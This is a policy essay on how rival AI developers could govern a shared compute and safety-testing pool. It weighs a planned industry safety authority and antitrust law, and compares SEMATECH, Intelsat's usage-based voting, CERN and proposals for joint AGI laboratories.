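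The authority hadn't launched when the detailed reports appeared in late September, and its name was still tentative. The target launch date was the end of 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI had confirmed that month that it was working on the idea with the other two, but nothing more.

Its planned work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, certifying independent auditors, and clarifying how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Some planners wanted it to add its own tests to those of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but hadn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If it did test models from several rivals, it would be the most likely operator of a shared pool for safety tests.

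Membership was also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would define that threshold, so three companies could decide when their competitors needed testing, which is close to what Gomez objects to.

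The planners had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, for senior positions, but hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. If she took the job while still running METR, she would be advising the body that certified it, so she would need to stay out of the certification decision.

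The planners' model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. Because of that supervision, courts have given self-regulators in the securities industry some protection from antitrust claims. The AI authority would have neither mandatory membership nor government oversight, so it would have to defend its rules in court and persuade companies to obey them.

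An authority running the pool might qualify for the limited protection that Congress gave standards organisations in 2004. That law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, and it requires an open process, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. An authority that excluded Meta and smaller developers from writing its rules could struggle to meet those requirements.

### What rival chipmakers were willing to share

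Even with government support, the members of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, wouldn't share their best work. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together contributed about as much.

SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop manufacturing processes together at a plant in Austin, Texas. But a chipmaker's process was one of its main advantages, and the companies with the best processes had the most to lose by revealing them. SEMATECH soon shifted much of its effort to improving the equipment that its members bought from outside suppliers. Every member benefited from more reliable machines without having to reveal how it would use them.

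AI developers could make a similar choice. A, B and C all need sealed test environments, software to monitor AI agents, and ways to check what a chip is running. They could pay a common supplier to improve these without showing each other their models. The four developers that used Irregular's faulty test environment would all have gained from a better one. This kind of pool would have less influence over which models its members trained, but it would be much easier to form.

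Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated how SEMATECH affected research spending by comparing members with other American chipmakers before and after the consortium began. Members' spending should have risen if the consortium pushed them into research they would otherwise have neglected, and fallen if it let them avoid repeating each other's work. They found that membership reduced the companies' combined research spending by about $300 million a year.

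Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence that the members were sharing results and avoiding duplication. The finding also weakened the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to fund it themselves. But the estimate measures only spending, not how much useful research the members did. Avoiding duplication might also be less desirable in safety testing, where a second team that repeats a test can catch the first team's mistake.

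SEMATECH's fees were a problem for smaller companies. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, while one with sales of $5 billion would have paid 0.3 per cent. Some small chipmakers complained that the government was subsidising a club for their larger rivals. Three founding members, including Micron, left in the early 1990s.

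### Can the founders keep a newcomer out?

Companies that own something together don't generally have to share it with everyone who asks, but the law is stricter when competitors can't do business without it. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railways had gained control of the bridges and terminals that other railways needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court let the group keep the system but required it to admit other railways on fair terms.

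A pool of 10,000 accelerators is unlikely to be that important, since a start-up could rent machines elsewhere. But a testing pool might be, if customers would buy only models with its certificate. A start-up that couldn't get tested would then be in much the same position as a railway that couldn't cross the river. The members could avoid the problem by testing outsiders' models at cost, without giving the outsiders a vote.

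The pool would also need a fair way to remove a user. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, and wouldn't give the firms a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. If the pool cut off C after a safety scare, it should explain why and let C respond, perhaps after briefly suspending C's access as an emergency measure.

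If the pool becomes a jointly owned company, antitrust agencies can review its creation as they would a merger. US law also limits when one person can serve as a director of two competing corporations. If the pool sold its spare capacity to the public and A had a cloud business, A's directors might not be able to sit on the pool's board.

### Votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, tied its members' votes to how much they used the system. Eleven countries set it up in 1964. Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites and began with about 61 per cent of the investment and votes. The other members accepted this because the United States had most of the technology, but they negotiated permanent terms that reduced American control from 1973.

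Under those terms, Intelsat regularly recalculated each member's share of the investment to match its share of the traffic. Members that used the system more bought a larger share from those that used it less. Board votes were generally proportional to investment, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent. An important decision normally needed the support of at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, so one or two large users couldn't decide alone.

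Suppose A, B and C apply the investment rule to machines worth $400 million, starting with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. In the first year A uses 45 per cent of the computing, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. B then pays $20 million for another 5 per cent of the pool, and C pays $40 million for another 10 per cent. A receives the $60 million, and its share falls to 45 per cent. C can no longer keep using twice its share without paying for it.

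This would discourage free-riding better than a fixed share, but it would penalise a small developer whose use suddenly grew. C might not have $40 million in the year it needed the most computing. A could also run pointless jobs to keep its votes, although it would give up the payment from B and C. The members could reduce both problems by averaging use over three years.

The voting rule would work less well with only three members. Under a 40 per cent cap, with A's surplus divided equally, A and B would each start with 40 per cent of the votes and C with 20 per cent. A two-thirds majority would require both A and B, so C's vote would never affect the result. The pool also couldn't copy the rule about four board members. Intelsat's terms better suited an organisation that grew to more than 100 members.

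Any country in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, could join Intelsat, and countries could use its satellites without joining. A member could leave on three months' notice. Competing with Intelsat was harder because members had to consult it before using a separate international system that might cause it significant economic harm. The United States decided in 1984 to allow private competitors, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

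### Proposals for a jointly owned AI laboratory

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that Intelsat is a better model than the physics laboratory CERN because such AI, like satellite communications, would be mainly a commercial technology. Their proposal would let the United States keep a leading role while giving its allies a share of the control and benefits.

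In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose a much stricter arrangement, in which member countries would support a single secure laboratory and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. This would remove the race between laboratories, but any flaw in that laboratory's judgement would affect everyone, and no competitor would be working on an alternative.

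In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would develop advanced AI and distribute it more widely. They also describe a narrower AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. The safety project would require less of its members, but developers would still have to hand over models they might prefer to keep secret.

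These proposals involve governments, whereas A, B and C are companies. A joint laboratory could still take its rules from any of the following four models.

| | SEMATECH | Intelsat after 1973 | CERN | MAGIC, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | Its own staff, with engineers on loan from members | Comsat at first, then its own staff | Its own staff, with visiting scientists | A single international laboratory |
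| Who votes? | Member companies, through the board | Members, mostly in proportion to investment | Member countries, with one vote each | Member countries |
| Who pays? | Members by sales, plus the government until the mid-1990s | Members in proportion to use | Members, broadly by national income | Member countries |
| Who can join? | American-owned chipmakers at first | Any country in the telecommunication union | Countries that its council admits | Countries that accept the ban |
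| What happens to a member that leaves? | It can continue its own research | It can leave on three months' notice | It can continue its own research | It loses the laboratory and faces a ban on replacing it |

SEMATECH would be the easiest model for rival companies to copy, because its members continued to compete and shared only the work they chose. Intelsat's rules would suit a pool that owned its machines and had many members with changing needs. CERN gives each country one vote, which is easier to accept when nobody expects to sell the results. The scheme in *MAGIC* would need governments, because private companies that agreed to close every other laboratory would create the kind of monopoly antitrust law forbids.

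A member's exit would be hardest to arrange in a joint laboratory that had trained a model. If A left a pool that only shared machines, it could take back its 6,000 accelerators after a notice period or accept payment for them. A model can't be divided that way. If A could take a copy, it could immediately compete with the others. If it couldn't, it would lose the result of years of investment, and might stay even after it had stopped trusting the other members.

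The members could settle this before training begins by giving a departing company a licence to use the model but not to train it further. A neutral laboratory could make the licence enforceable by holding the only copy of the weights and giving former members access through an API. But a former member would then depend on an organisation that its competitors controlled.
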